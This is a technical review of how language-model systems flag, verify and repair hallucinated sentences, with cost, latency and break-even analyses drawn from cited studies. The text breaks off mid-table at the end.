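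This rule is an illustration, and none of the six methods uses it to choose sentences. It follows a document search method called maximal marginal relevance, which favours results that are relevant but different from those already selected. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a hallucination detector that uses this method to select evidence. Token-Guard does nearly the opposite by rewarding tokens that resemble the text so far, which may encourage repetition.

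### Short sentences are easier to get right

A program that always chooses the most factually consistent candidate may produce an accurate answer that contains little information, because a short sentence such as "Tarrant was a clockmaker" would score higher than most longer ones. Malon and Zhu guarded against the extreme case by giving a score of zero to any candidate without both a subject and a verb, but a short sentence that says little can still pass.

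Wu and colleagues found that keeping more beams generally reduced the number of claims in an answer. This may be because their search stops as soon as any beam is complete, so more beams make an early ending more likely. *CLOSE* reports a similar loss of content in image descriptions. Dropping any beam that was about to name a suspect object halved the share of descriptions containing a hallucination, but lost 7% of the objects actually in the picture. A stricter setting cut the share by 87% but lost 26% of the real objects.

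In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), the user sets a minimum level of factuality, and the model must give as much information as it can without going below it. A reranker could do the same by choosing the candidate with the most supported claims from those that meet the minimum. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes making the selection before the model writes its answer. A reasoning model explores the question freely, estimates how reliable each step is, and uses only the reliable content in its answer. Because the model selects pieces of information rather than whole sentences, a vague sentence has no built-in advantage.

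### More candidates also test the scorer

Suppose the model has no information about when Tarrant built the clock, so every candidate gives a wrong year. If the scorer wrongly passes 5% of false sentences and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes rises from 5% with one candidate to 64% with 20. The program then presents a false sentence as the best of 20. Extra candidates help if the model sometimes gets the fact right, but otherwise they only increase the chance that a false sentence passes.

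Monitoring Decoding's formula can favor a token to which both models assign a much lower probability than another. Suppose the program is revising a passage and the smaller model assigns a probability of 60% to 1889 and 2% to 1902, while the larger model assigns them 80% and 10%. Dividing the larger model's probability by the smaller model's gives 1.3 for 1889 and 5 for 1902, so the program would choose 1902. Limiting the choice to the smaller model's top few tokens makes this less common but doesn't rule it out.

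Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness first fell and then rose as they sampled more candidates. They recommend modest numbers of both candidates and beams.

Selection can also make a method look better than it is if researchers grade the output with a tool similar to the one used to select it. Malon and Zhu avoided some of SelfCheckGPT's scoring methods partly because using them would have effectively meant selecting the output with the evaluator. Sridhar and Visser chose summaries with an entailment model, so their small gain in human ratings is better evidence than any gain on SummaC, which also relies on entailment.

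*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses two scores during the search, one for the steps so far and one that estimates how well the reasoning will probably turn out. A candidate that does well on one score because of a flaw in it may do badly on the other. For factual text, a program could also check the chosen sentence against an outside source that wasn't used in the selection. This takes only one check per sentence.

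## How often are errors missed and correct sentences stopped?

A checking loop can make mistakes when flagging, verifying or repairing a sentence. The damage depends on which step goes wrong and whether the sentence was originally true.

| Step that fails | Effect on a false sentence | Effect on a true sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The program never checks it | The program runs an unnecessary check |
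| Verdict | The program accepts it | The program sends it for repair |
| Repair | It stays false | It becomes false or loses a correct detail |

The loop corrects a false sentence only if flagging, judging and rewriting all work. All three have to fail before it spoils a true one. Suppose a model correctly writes that Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in 1889, but the sentence is flagged because the model gave the year a low probability. The flag does no harm if the judge is good, because it will find a page with the date and leave the sentence alone. If the judge misreads the page, the model has to rewrite a sentence that was already right.

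### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A confidence flag works only if the model's confidence is lower for false sentences than for true ones. The flag fails when the training text contains the error. If most web pages about Aldersby gave the wrong year for the clock, the model would learn that year the same way it learns correct dates, give it a high probability, and repeat it in every sample. Neither token probabilities nor SelfCheckGPT would then flag the sentence.

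Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about which drug to give a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The base version changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and the correct answer was amoxicillin. Comparing several answers would reveal that the base version was guessing but would miss the instruction-tuned version's error.

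The researchers tested 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024, on eight sets of questions. They rearranged or reworded each prompt and counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, were stable. On Med-HALT, a medical set, far more answers looked like guesses. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of Med-HALT right however the researchers arranged the options, but it changed its answer on about 60% of the questions.

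Ganesh and colleagues then compared four detection scores, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, and concluded that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness". Their TruthfulQA results fit this conclusion well, since all four scores differed between stable and unstable answers but none differed significantly between right and wrong ones. But on Med-HALT and a dataset based on Wikipedia, six of the eight comparisons between right and wrong answers were significant. The test also used only each model's average scores, which discards much of the information a detector could use. The conclusion seems sound for widespread misconceptions but too strong for errors in general.

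### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors have causes other than bad training data. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on facts that a model had already given correctly. They kept only the trivia questions that it answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. Another describes a student who only needs to pass a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes.

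Some of the answers changed from right to wrong. The researchers chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it, depending on the model, the questions and the confidence measure. Measuring how much repeated answers varied missed more of these errors than using token probabilities.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary prompts and found a similar range, 9% to 43%. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

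Some of these mistakes recurred when the prompt changed. With Llama on one set of questions, the confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. A program that rewords a question and asks again will therefore sometimes get the same wrong answer, again with high confidence.

Confident errors were fairly rare, however. With the ordinary prompts, the models wrongly answered 4% to 11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and fewer than half of those errors were confident, so confident errors occurred on under 5% of such questions. The experiments also left out facts the models had never learned and misconceptions they repeated every time, so the 9% to 43% is not the share of all hallucinations that a flag would miss.

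In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) looked at errors that no rewording could fix. For each trivia question that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B got wrong, they tried other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. They classed an error as recoverable if any version produced the right answer, and as persistent if every version produced a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. They then sorted the errors again after adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know".

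The table shows how often seven detectors based on uncertainty missed each kind of error, on average.

| Kind of error | Missed, without the invitation | Missed, with the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 36% | 36% |
| Persistent and confident | 34% | 50% |
| Model expressed doubt in at least one version | 23% | 31% |

The invitation to express doubt changed only how the researchers sorted the errors, because the detectors saw just the original questions. It cut persistent errors from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, because the models expressed doubt about most of the other wrong answers when they had the chance. The 50% figure therefore applies to a small group of especially persistent errors. It also varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

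The detectors were best at finding errors the model would admit doubt about if asked. As developers train models to decline questions instead of guessing, more of the remaining errors will be confident ones. A confidence flag could then miss a larger share of errors even as the total number falls.

### Instruction tuning and misplaced confidence

Chatbots go through instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests but often makes its confidence scores less reliable. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) used nine sets of reasoning problems to compare two open models before and after tuning. Each model answered every problem 40 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They evaluated these confidence estimates with Brier scores, where lower is better.

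| Model | Base version | After instruction tuning | After further training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.216 | Not tested |
| OLMo 7B | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.268 |

Brier scores got worse at each training stage, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two small models, only one of which had the additional preference training. A Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so part of the change may reflect accuracy instead of calibration. When Lyu and colleagues used token probabilities as the confidence score, tuning worsened Mistral's Brier score but improved OLMo's.

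Simhi's experiments also support this. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 50% to about 20% of its errors, while the tuned version assigned at least 90% to about the same share. A threshold that suited the base model would therefore miss many more of the tuned model's errors. Developers can raise the threshold, but if the tuned model also assigns very high probabilities to its correct answers, there is little room to separate them from its errors.

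Larger models seem better calibrated overall. Lyu and colleagues found that the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.232 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 0.154 for the 70-billion version. But in Simhi's tests, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigned at least as much confidence to its errors as a 9-billion one did. Both results can hold if a larger model makes fewer errors but assigns just as much confidence to those it still makes.

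### Finding errors that the model is sure about

A probe reads the model's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain about its next word. In the *HACK* experiments, Simhi and colleagues compared several ways of getting a model to withhold wrong answers. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the fewest confident errors, uncertainty measures caught more, and probes caught the most. The researchers then trained a probe on a set of errors, 65% of which were confident. It outperformed the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points but still missed some confident errors.

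Kim and colleagues also found that detectors using internal signals caught persistent errors better than the other uncertainty methods. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and if the labels come from web searches and the web repeats a misconception, the misconception will be labelled as true.

A simpler precaution is to check a random sample of the unflagged sentences. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 50 of them false, and the detector flags 70% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 870 unflagged sentences, 15 of them false. Checking a random tenth of these would take 87 extra checks and find one or two errors on average.

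Random checks are therefore an inefficient way to fix errors, but they can show how many errors the flag misses and which subjects they concern. A developer who looks only at flagged sentences cannot notice a mistake that the model makes confidently, even if it makes it every day. However, at the error rates of the 2023 web check described below, the judge would also reject about 41 of the roughly 85 true sentences in the sample, so a person would have to review the rejections before using them to estimate the miss rate.

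### When the flag is the last word

Flagging a correct sentence by mistake does much more harm if the program withholds the answer instead of checking it. Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers with their probe on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. If any token's score rose above a threshold, the program stopped the model and returned "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With a stricter threshold, it attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues call this impractical for real use.

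Their more detailed results show where the loss comes from. On medical questions the probes hadn't been trained on, the better of the two kinds of probe caught 71% of false entities in Llama 3.3 70B's answers while flagging 10% of the correct ones. At that rate, an answer with ten correct entities would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. A loop that sends flagged sentences to a judge can tolerate these false alarms, since most of the correct sentences should pass the check.

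### How often the judge rejects a true sentence

Varshney and colleagues tested the web check from their July 2023 system on its own. They switched off the confidence filter and checked every concept in every sentence. A sentence failed if any of its concepts failed.

| Check | Unit | False ones rejected | True ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 from memory | Sentence | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 with Bing | Sentence | 86% | 48% |
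| GPT-3.5 from memory | Concept | 46% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 with Bing | Concept | 88% | 32% |

According to the abstract, the method catches about 88% of hallucinations, which is the figure for concepts. The abstract mentions false alarms but doesn't give their rate. Of the 750 sentences in the dataset, about 356 were false and 394 were true. The web check would have rejected about 306 of the false sentences and 189 of the true ones, or two-thirds of all the sentences.

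Web search caught many more errors than the model's memory did, but it also rejected more true sentences. The design probably explains much of this, because the model had no "not enough evidence" option and a single "no" was enough to reject a sentence with three or four concepts.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a more recent judge that labelled the data for Obeso's probes, caught 81% of the planted errors in individual details and rejected 16% of the unchanged entities. Its false-alarm rate was half that of GPT-3.5 on concepts, but it missed a slightly larger share of errors. The comparison is rough because Claude's test passages came from Wikipedia, where a search can easily find the original facts.

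With a false-alarm rate of 16% per entity, a judge would reject about 40% of true sentences containing three entities if its mistakes were independent. In practice, mistakes cluster in the same sentences, so fewer true sentences are rejected. GPT-3.5 had a false-alarm rate of 32% per concept. If its mistakes were independent, it would have rejected about 70% of true sentences of average length, but it rejected 48%.

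Current judges also miss errors. EAVer, the fact-checking system from September 2026, accepted 36% of unsupported claims in the human-labeled test. So although the false-alarm rate seems to have fallen since 2023, it isn't clear that judges now miss fewer errors.

A verdict can also change with the wording of the search. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia documents before asking them questions. This improved accuracy overall, but many answers that had been consistently wrong became inconsistent, because different wordings of the same question retrieved different documents. The study tested question answering, but a judge that depends on search results has the same weakness. Running the search again with another wording would show which verdicts depend on the wording.

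### Repairs that fail and repairs that do harm

Varshney and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 repair the sentences that the web check rejected. They report the results as shares of all repaired sentences.

| Before repair | After repair | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | 40.81% |
| False | False | 30.04% |
| True | True | 28.26% |
| True | False | 0.89% |

About 71% of these sentences were false, and the repair fixed 57.6% of them. The other 29% were true, and the repair made 3.06% of those false. The table therefore contradicts the abstract's claim that the repair step "does not introduce new hallucinations" even when the check has wrongly rejected a true sentence.

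The 3.06% figure is uncertain. The paper gives only percentages, but if the test covered the roughly 500 sentences that the web check would have rejected, 0.89% is four or five sentences. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 7%.

It also counts only sentences that became false. If a repair removes a true detail because Bing didn't find it, the table records the repair as harmless.

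Some of the failed repairs still improved the sentence. The model had written that Freddie Frith, a motorcycle racer, was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The repair correctly changed his birth to Grimsby in 1909, but it said his career began in 1935 instead of 1930. Since one error remained, the sentence still counted as false.

In the detection test, 62% of rejected sentences were false, but in the repair test the figure was 71%. Both figures should describe sentences rejected by the same web check, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have used the confidence filter for the repair test, which would have kept some true sentences from reaching the judge. The mismatch means the two tests may not cover the same sentences, so combining their results is riskier. It doesn't change the 57.6% or the 3.06%, since each concerns only false or only true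 sentences.

The two rates can still be combined for comparison with the full loop. If the check catches 86% of false sentences and the repair fixes 57.6% of those, together they fix about half. Applied to finished articles in which 47.5% of sentences are false, they would leave about 25% false. Running the loop during generation left only 14.5% false. Early repairs may have prevented later errors, although differences between the tests could also explain some of the gap.

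Persistent errors seem harder to repair as well as harder to flag. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, and methods without it corrected almost none. The researchers suggest that outside material helps only if it contains the fact the model lacks, and the methods they tested didn't check for this.

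### What happens when few sentences are false

GPT-3.5 got nearly half of its sentences wrong, so a check could reject many true sentences and still catch far more false ones. Current models make fewer errors, so a check with the same rates would catch fewer false sentences and reject more true ones. The table applies the 2023 rates to 1,000 sentences, all of which go through the web check without a confidence filter.

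| False at the start | False ones rejected | True ones rejected | Fixed | Spoiled | False at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 408 | 252 | 235 | 8 | 248 |
| 50 | 43 | 456 | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| 29 | 25 | 466 | 14 | 14 | 29 |
| 10 | 9 | 475 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

When 5% of sentences are false, the check rejects about 499 sentences, of which 456 are true. Rewriting the rejected sentences removes only 11 errors on balance. When 1% are false, rewriting doubles the number of errors.

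To find where the benefit disappears, let $h$ be the share of sentences that are false at the start. The shares that the loop fixes and spoils are

fixed: $h \times 0.860 \times 0.576 = 0.495h$

spoiled: $(1-h) \times 0.480 \times 0.0306 = 0.0147(1-h)$

The two are equal when $h$ is about 2.9%. Below that, the repairs create more false sentences than they remove.

This calculation assumes that rates measured on GPT-3.5 carry over to other models, which nobody has shown. A 2026 model would probably misread search results less often and make more careful repairs, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch. The break-even point is very sensitive to the spoiling rate. It falls to about 1% if repairs spoil 1% of the true sentences they touch, and rises to about 6% if they spoil 7%.

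A better judge also lowers the break-even point. It is about 1% with the rates from the Claude test and the same repair rates as before. This is a favourable case because it assumes each sentence has only one entity to check.

These percentages are well within the range of current models. In ordinary ChatGPT use with web access, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, and later models have improved on that. Errors also tend to cluster in a few answers, and the repair step can only make an error-free answer worse.

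### How the flag protects true sentences

Switching the confidence flag back on changes the calculation considerably. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 sentences are false, and that the flag catches 70% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. The judge then checks only 35 false sentences and 95 true ones. At the 2023 rates, it rejects 30 of the false sentences and 46 of the true ones. The repair corrects 17 false sentences and introduces an error into one true sentence.

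That leaves 34 false sentences, fewer than the 39 that remain when the program checks every sentence. The flag misses 15 errors, so the judge never checks them, but it also keeps an unreliable judge from checking 855 true sentences. With this flag, repairs do net harm only when fewer than about 0.4% of sentences are false, compared with 2.9% without it.

Checking every sentence would remove more errors if the judge were very accurate, but with a poor judge, checking only the flagged sentences can make the final text more accurate as well as reduce the number of searches. The example assumes that the flag and the judge make unrelated mistakes, which is probably too optimistic. The model is likely to assign a low probability to a true but obscure detail, such as the name of Ellen Tarrant's apprentice, and the search results are likely to omit it. The true sentences that reach the judge would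 then be the ones it is most likely to reject.

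## What does checking cost, and when is it worth paying?

The confidence flag protects true sentences and also reduces the number of searches and verdicts. The savings depend on how much money and time each search and verdict takes.

### The bill for a 20-sentence answer

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences with $k$ claims each, and the program flags a share $f$ of the sentences. The total cost is

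$C = G + nS + fn \, [k(q + v) + rR]$

Writing the answer costs $G$, and scoring one sentence costs $S$. A search query costs $q$, a verdict costs $v$, and a repair costs $R$. A share $r$ of the checked sentences fail and need a repair.

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences with three claims each. Writing it costs 1.5 cents, a search costs 2.5 cents and a verdict costs 0.1 cents, all close to figures from the studies described below. The 0.5 cents for a repair is a guess. Scoring confidence is free because the program uses token probabilities. Suppose also that 4 sentences fail if the program checks all 20, and 2 fail if it checks only the 6 least confident (30%).

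| Cents | Check all 20 | Check the least confident 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Searches | 150.0 | 45.0 |
| Verdicts | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Repairs | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 159.5 | 49.3 |

Checking every sentence costs about 100 times as much as writing the answer. Checking only flagged sentences cuts that cost by 69%, almost exactly the share of sentences skipped, because searches make up more than 90% of the cost either way. Running one search per sentence instead of one per claim would lower the cost to 59.5 cents for checking everything and 19.3 cents for checking only flagged sentences, so sharing searches saves nearly as much as flagging does. EAVer saves more by sharing a search among related claims from anywhere in a response.

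### Searches cost more than verdicts

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading articles and a Claude agent fact-check them. An average article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. The checking cost consisted of 11.46 cents for web searches, at 2.5 cents each, and 6.40 cents for the model. If the model's price fell by 90%, checking an article would still cost about 12 cents. These articles were meant to deceive, so an ordinary answer may need fewer searches.

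Checks that don't need a search are much cheaper. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) graded long AI-written research reports and compared their claims with the web pages they cited, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| What the judge receives | Price per 1,000 claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One claim and the full page | $12.84 | 87.3 |
| 20 claims that cite the same page, and the full page | $3.46 | 91.6 |
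| 20 claims that cite the same page, and only the relevant passages | $0.95 | 87.3 |

The cheapest method, judging claims in groups of 20, was as accurate as judging them one at a time and cost less than a tenth as much. But a loop that pauses after every sentence has only about three claims to judge at once, so it can't form groups that large. At the one-claim price, the 60 verdicts in the example would cost 77 cents instead of 6. Checking a finished answer is therefore cheaper, but the evidence on snowballing supports checking each sentence as the model writes it.

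Prices also depend on how many times a method calls the model. *CoVer* (2026) estimates that several kinds of fact-checking methods cost 0.3 to 0.5 cents per request with a single call, and up to 2.4 cents with an average of about five calls.

### Deciding what to check before checking it

Some requests, such as one for a poem about autumn, don't need fact-checking. In December 2025 vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, described a checker called HaluGate. Its first filter classifies each prompt by whether the answer will need fact-checking, as it would for a question about Einstein's birth date. The filter takes about 12 milliseconds and was right on 96.4% of validation examples.

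If the prompt passes the filter and the model has used a tool such as a database, HaluGate compares the answer with the tool's output. One small model marks unsupported words, and an entailment model then sorts them into contradictions, unconfirmed details and false alarms. The whole process typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases. It is fast partly because it never searches the web. If there is no tool output, HaluGate can only label the answer unverified.

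vLLM estimates that about 35% of requests in live use are non-factual and claims that the filter makes checking 72.2% more efficient. Skipping 35% of the checks can't save 72% of the work unless the skipped requests are much longer than the rest, and the project doesn't explain the difference.

A program can also choose a detector based on how likely an answer is to contain a hallucination. Cherif (2026) tested this approach, called adaptive routing, in *HalluScan*. A small classifier estimates the risk, and the program then sends low-risk answers to a quick comparison of repeated samples, medium-risk answers to an entailment model and high-risk answers to a check that searches for evidence. Routing took an average of 9.4 seconds per question, compared with 18.5 seconds when the entailment model checked every answer.

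According to the abstract, routing halves the cost and lowers AUROC by only 0.1%. The results section shows a much larger loss, from 0.88 without routing to 0.85 with it. Cherif also used only 24 questions and trained the classifier on results from the same benchmark. The quick methods reportedly take under a millisecond, but that seems to exclude the time needed to generate the extra samples they compare. Routing may well save money, but this test is weak evidence of how much.

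### How long the reader waits

The delay has the same structure as the cost. If the program checks one claim at a time, the total time is

$T = T_G + fn \, [k(t_q + t_v) + r \, t_R]$

where $T_G$ is the writing time and $t_q$, $t_v$ and $t_R$ are the times for a search, a verdict and a repair. If it checks all the claims in a sentence in parallel, $k$ drops out, because three checks take about as long as one.

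Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to write the 20 sentences, a search takes 1 second, and a verdict and a repair take 2 seconds each. As before, the program repairs 4 sentences if it checks all 20, and 2 if it checks only the flagged ones.

| Schedule | Check all 20 | Check the least confident 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time | 198 seconds | 68 seconds |
| All claims in a sentence at once | 78 seconds | 32 seconds |
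| The same, with a judge that takes 0.15 seconds | 41 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Everything at once, after the answer is complete | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

In the last row, flagging low-confidence sentences saves money but no time. That schedule is the fastest, but the model writes the whole answer with any early errors still in its input.

Both verdict times are realistic. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.15 seconds for Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. With Jev as the judge, the search takes most of the checking time.

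Parallel checks rarely finish in the ideal time, because the results have to wait for the slowest one. In Li and colleagues' timing test, one GPT-6 verdict in 20 took longer than 3.86 seconds. If delays are independent, about one sentence in seven would have at least one verdict that slow among its three claims. The hardware can add to the delay. *Grounding Probes* reports that running two detectors at once, each on its own graphics card, took 33% longer than the slower one should have needed.

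Servers that handle many users at once often process requests in batches, so checking can also leave processors idle. When uncertainty decides where each request stops for a check, requests that stop early must wait for the slowest one (*STARS*, 2025). Checking every request after the same number of tokens avoids the wait, but the stops may then fall in the middle of a sentence.

Some checks are fast. The system in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) ran on a laptop and checked claims about a video against the video's frames. Checking a claim took about a quarter as long as drafting it, because the evidence was already on the machine and the entailment model was small. EVER, which searched the web, took minutes per biography.

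### What a reader of streamed text would notice

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A checking program can hold back each sentence until the check is finished. A 19-word sentence takes about five seconds to read at four words per second. In the example, writing a sentence and checking its claims in parallel takes 3.5 seconds, so the text would stay ahead of the reader even if the program checked every sentence. The reader would notice a slow start and perhaps a short pause after a repair.

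If the program checked one claim at a time, each sentence would take 9.5 seconds, and the reader would wait after every one. Checking only flagged sentences would remove most of these pauses, because the program could get ahead of the reader during the unflagged ones. The delays would still affect people who skim and any program that needs the complete answer.

The alternative is to show each sentence immediately and correct it later. The reader never waits, but may copy the date of Ellen Tarrant's clock into an email as 1887 before the program corrects it to 1889. If the model has already written other sentences that depend on the date, the program has to rewrite those too.

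*FreoStream* (2026) describes a compromise for filtering unsafe text. A fast detector checks the text as the model writes it. If the detector flags a passage, a slower checker examines it while the model keeps writing, and the program stops the text only if the slower checker flags it too. For fact-checking, this would prevent most pauses caused by false alarms, but a false sentence could be on the screen for a few seconds before the second check finishes.

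### A rule for deciding when to check

Checking a sentence makes sense when the expected benefit of a successful repair exceeds the price of the check plus the expected damage from a false alarm:

$p \cdot d \cdot g \cdot B > c + (1 - p) \cdot a \cdot w \cdot D$

On the left, $p$ is the chance that the sentence is false, $d$ is the chance that the judge rejects a false sentence, $g$ is the chance that the repair then fixes it, and $B$ is the value of removing the error. On the right, $c$ is the cost of the check and any repair, $a$ is the chance that the judge rejects a true sentence, $w$ is the chance that the repair then spoils it, and $D$ is the damage if it does.

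The table shows the probability of a sentence being false above which checking it is worth the price. It uses the error rates from the 2023 web check and assumes that the harm of adding an error equals the benefit of removing one. The prices come from the example, with either three searches per sentence or one.

| Value of removing an error | Three searches (7.9 cents) | One search (2.9 cents) | Free check |
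|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Never worth it | 60% | 2.9% |
| $1 | 18% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| $10 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

A web check is rarely worth its price for casual questions, where an error might cause the reader a few cents' worth of trouble. For a medical or legal answer, the price hardly matters, and the judge's false alarms limit when checking is worthwhile. The last column shows the break-even point from the base-rate calculation.

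Because $p$ is a probability, the rule needs either a calibrated confidence score or a threshold chosen on labelled examples. If delay matters, developers can add the value of the reader's time to $c$.

A check is also useless if no result would change what the program does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes a test in which language models could pay to try out a partner before relying on it. They bought 108 trials that weren't worth the fee, and 61 of those couldn't have improved the decision. A developer should therefore be wary of letting the model decide when to search.

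The same reasoning applies to repeated repairs. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) gives the gain from one more round as

$G_k = (1 - b_k)\alpha - b_k\beta$

where $b_k$ is the share of outputs that are already valid, $\alpha$ the chance that a repair fixes an invalid one and $\beta$ the chance that it damages a valid one. As more outputs become valid, there is less to fix and more to damage. In one test on plans written by AI agents, always running five rounds cut the share of valid plans from 72.7% to 9.7%. Stopping as soon as the formula predicted no gain kept it at 66.3%, which was still worse than making no repairs.

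### Do cheap judges make the confidence flag unnecessary?

Checking a claim can now cost almost nothing. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims and accompanying documents. Jev cost less than 5 cents per 1,000 claims, while GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93, or 187 times as much. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

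At Jev's price, all 60 verdicts in the example would cost about 0.3 cents. A confidence flag therefore saves almost no money when the evidence is already available, as with a contract or the output of a tool. When every claim needs a web search, the flag still saves about 70% of the bill, because cheaper models don't lower the price of searches. The flag also protects true sentences, whatever the judge costs.

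Of the two judges, Jev accepted more unsupported claims (23%, versus 14% for GPT-6 Astra), but the published totals imply that it rejected fewer supported claims (18% versus 27%). If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported and these rates held, GPT-6 Astra would catch four or five more unsupported claims than Jev but wrongly reject about 80 more supported ones.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for such choices. A stronger check is worth its extra price if that price is no more than the product of three factors: the cost of an error, the chance of an error, and the extra share of errors that the check catches. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra would be worth paying for here if catching an error saved about $2 or more. This estimate ignores its extra false alarms, which could easily reverse the answer.

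False alarms are especially expensive when people review them. *DATUM* (2026) calculates the expected cost per item as

$E = m + R \cdot \frac{\text{rejected} + \text{undecided}}{N} + L \cdot \frac{\text{missed}}{N}$

where $m$ is the price of the automatic check, $R$ the price of a human review, $L$ the cost of a missed error and $N$ the number of items. In the same 1,000 claims, GPT-6 Astra would send about 85 more to a reviewer than Jev would. At 50 cents per review, those would cost about $42, nearly five times the difference in model prices.

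Without a reviewer, false alarms reach the program's users. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for checking citations, concludes that using language models for this task is worthwhile only where errors are common or a person screens out the false alarms. Systems that let the model look things up several times cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

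### Using confidence to choose the judge

The program can also accept a cheap judge's verdict when that judge's confidence is high and send the other claims to an expensive judge. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to mathematics and to tasks that need a series of decisions. The approach was about as reliable as running the expensive check every time and cost much less.

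For factual claims, the results are less clear. Do Rosario and Atef used confidence to choose about 30% of claims to send from Jev to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost per 1,000 claims from $8.93 to $2.92 with no measurable loss in balanced accuracy. However, the two models together accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Sending a similar share at random cost $2.81 and scored slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Most of the saving therefore came from using GPT-6 Astra less often, and the sample was too small to show whether choosing claims by confidence works better than choosing them at random. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim checking, though they released their predictions and code.

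Li and colleagues found stronger support for using confidence, though mostly on the different task of choosing the better of two responses. They fixed the threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs. The program sent 31% of these to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of its price. On two harder sets of questions, where Jev alone was 14 points behind, the program sent 74% to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the price.

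In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), two cheap models checked every claim, and a third, more expensive model checked it too unless both were highly confident that the document supported it. The cheap models settled only 20% of the 29,320 claims on their own, but they were right on 98.7% of those. Hobbs and Hinson tuned the system for accuracy, so a looser confidence threshold would save more.

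### Paying for a better first attempt instead

A developer could also spend the money on the first draft instead of on checking. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares these two choices on reasoning questions. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem. A program could then accept the answer or have the same model check it in at least two ways, for example by substituting the answer back into the problem or solving it by another route. The model kept the answer if it passed the check and repaired it if it failed.

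To decide which answers to check, the researchers trained a small classifier on 2,000 mathematics problems. It predicted whether a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, not just whether the answer was wrong. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without adjusting it for GSM8K. For comparison, they gave the model up to 8,192 tokens for its first attempt and didn't check the result.

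| Method | MATH500: correct | Tokens | Right answers spoiled | GSM8K: correct | Tokens | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt, no check | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0 | 93.4% | 1,180 | 0 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
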